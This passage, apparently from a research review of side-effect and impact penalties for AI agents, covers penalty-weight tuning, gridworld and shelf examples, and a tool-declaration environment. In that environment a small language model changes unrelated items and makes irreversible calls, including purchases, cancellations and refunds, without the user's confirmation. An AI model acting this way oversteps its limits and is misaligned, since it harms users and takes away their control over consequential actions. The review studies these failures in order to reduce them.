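| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 21.5% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 30.0% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 12.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but in the software test the agent solved far fewer problems when it was cautious. It solved 29.0% of the problems when it ignored the reviewers, 15.3% with a 10% target, and 12.0% when it always chose the least ambitious solution.

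Overman and Bayati compared the adjustable weight directly with a fixed one in a gridworld, where an agent crossed a field with many animals in summer and few in winter. In 70 steps of summer, the agent did 61 units of harm with the adjustable weight and 88 with the fixed one. In winter, the agent with the adjustable weight explored 36 squares instead of 19, but did 55 units of harm instead of 19. Over both seasons, it did slightly more harm with the adjustable weight, 116 units against 107. Overman and Bayati consider the extra harm in winter a reasonable trade-off for the exploration. The method controls how often harm occurs, not how much harm there is, and they say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

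The same update could set the weight of only some forms of influence penalty. The state form gives every action in a given state the same penalty, so changing its weight would never change which action the agent picks at that step. The no-op form gives harmless movements a penalty of zero, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. A variant of the result requires only that every harmful action has a penalty above some positive minimum. Toppling a vase meets this condition, but mislabelling a bottle does not if the drug and the label are separate entities. In that case, λ could rise without limit while the agent kept mislabelling bottles.

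The update also cannot repair a penalty that ranks plans in the wrong order. On the shelf with the flour, the no-op form assigns a penalty of 3 to moving the jars and 1 to breaking the vase. If each plan is a single action worth 10 points and λ starts at 1, the robot breaks vases until λ exceeds 10, does nothing until λ falls below 10 again, and then breaks another vase. With a target of 10%, the guarantee would hold throughout, but the robot would eventually break a vase in about one job out of ten and leave the other nine undone, without ever moving the jars.

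### Emails, meetings and orders

Software agents avoid much of the estimation problem, because their environment consists of named items and their actions are calls to known programs. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a test environment in which each tool has a declaration listing the items it reads and writes and its type of effect: computing something, reading data, making a change that the agent can correct, or making a change that nobody can undo. For instance, the tool for moving a meeting reads and writes the entry for that one meeting.

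A program checks an agent's work by replaying the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the environment. The agent fails if any item outside its goal changed, or if it did something irreversible without the user's confirmation. When the tools behave predictably, the replay gives an exact no-op comparison, showing whether each item differs from what it would have been without the call.

A small language model, Qwen3-4B, changed unrelated items in 10% of 498 office tasks and made 94 irreversible calls without asking. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it solved 99% of the tasks with no violations. The training transferred poorly to an online shop with unfamiliar tools. In 547 shopping tasks, the original model made 7 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds, while versions trained only on correct examples made between 19 and 64. When each tool's description included its declared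 effects, the number was 19 instead of 24, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Kovalenko and Redchych also trained the model on pairs of good and bad actions, which is the closest they come to a penalty. One method of doing this cut the unconfirmed calls in the shop from 24 to 5, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed from 84% to 67%. The bad actions included wasteful and incorrect calls as well as dangerous ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discouraging side effects.

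Declarations have limits as a source of influence scores. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, and creating a meeting similarly adds an entry to a calendar, so the no-op form would give both a penalty of 1. The environment classes the email as irreversible because other people have read it, but the recorded state doesn't include that consequence. Outside a test environment, the declarations may also be missing or wrong. A widely used standard for connecting agents to tools lets developers mark a tool as destructive, but the mark is only advisory.

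### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have penalized an agent for the mutual information between its actions and individual objects. DUSDi comes closest, but it limits the mutual information between an object and the agent's choice of skill, not its individual actions. The evidence on influence penalties therefore consists of tests of an estimator for other purposes, experiments on different penalties, and calculations for small examples.

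A useful test would run every penalty on the same tasks: relative reachability (RR), AUP, and the three influence forms, all with the same baseline where they use one. It should include an agent with no penalty and an agent that is penalized for each disturbed object, whatever the cause. Each penalty should be tried at the same number of weights, with the weight chosen on one set of scenes and tested on another. Reporting the damage and the completed tasks at every weight would show whether a good weight is easy to find.

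The first stage could use small worlds with known probabilities, where a program can compute each penalty exactly. According to the calculations, an agent at the bench should topple the vase at once with the state form. With the no-op form, an agent at the shelf should break the vase instead of moving three jars. RR should avoid both mistakes.

The second stage would keep the same worlds but replace the exact probabilities with a learned network, so that any new failure must come from estimation. The experimenter should measure the network's errors in the states that the trained agent visits, not just in a fixed set of recordings. A simulator allows this without approximate labels, because it can be reset to the same state and run with other actions. Seitzer and colleagues did this in a simple sliding game, where they applied full acceleration in each direction and checked whether the object's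 state changed.

The last stage would move to cluttered rooms like those in RoboPRO, where RR would need an approximation. Some scenes should contain a second robot or a rotating table, so that objects also move for reasons unrelated to the agent. In rooms where only the agent moves things, a simple count of disturbed objects may do as well as the no-op form with much less computation. Any advantage of the no-op form over the count should appear in the scenes where other things move.
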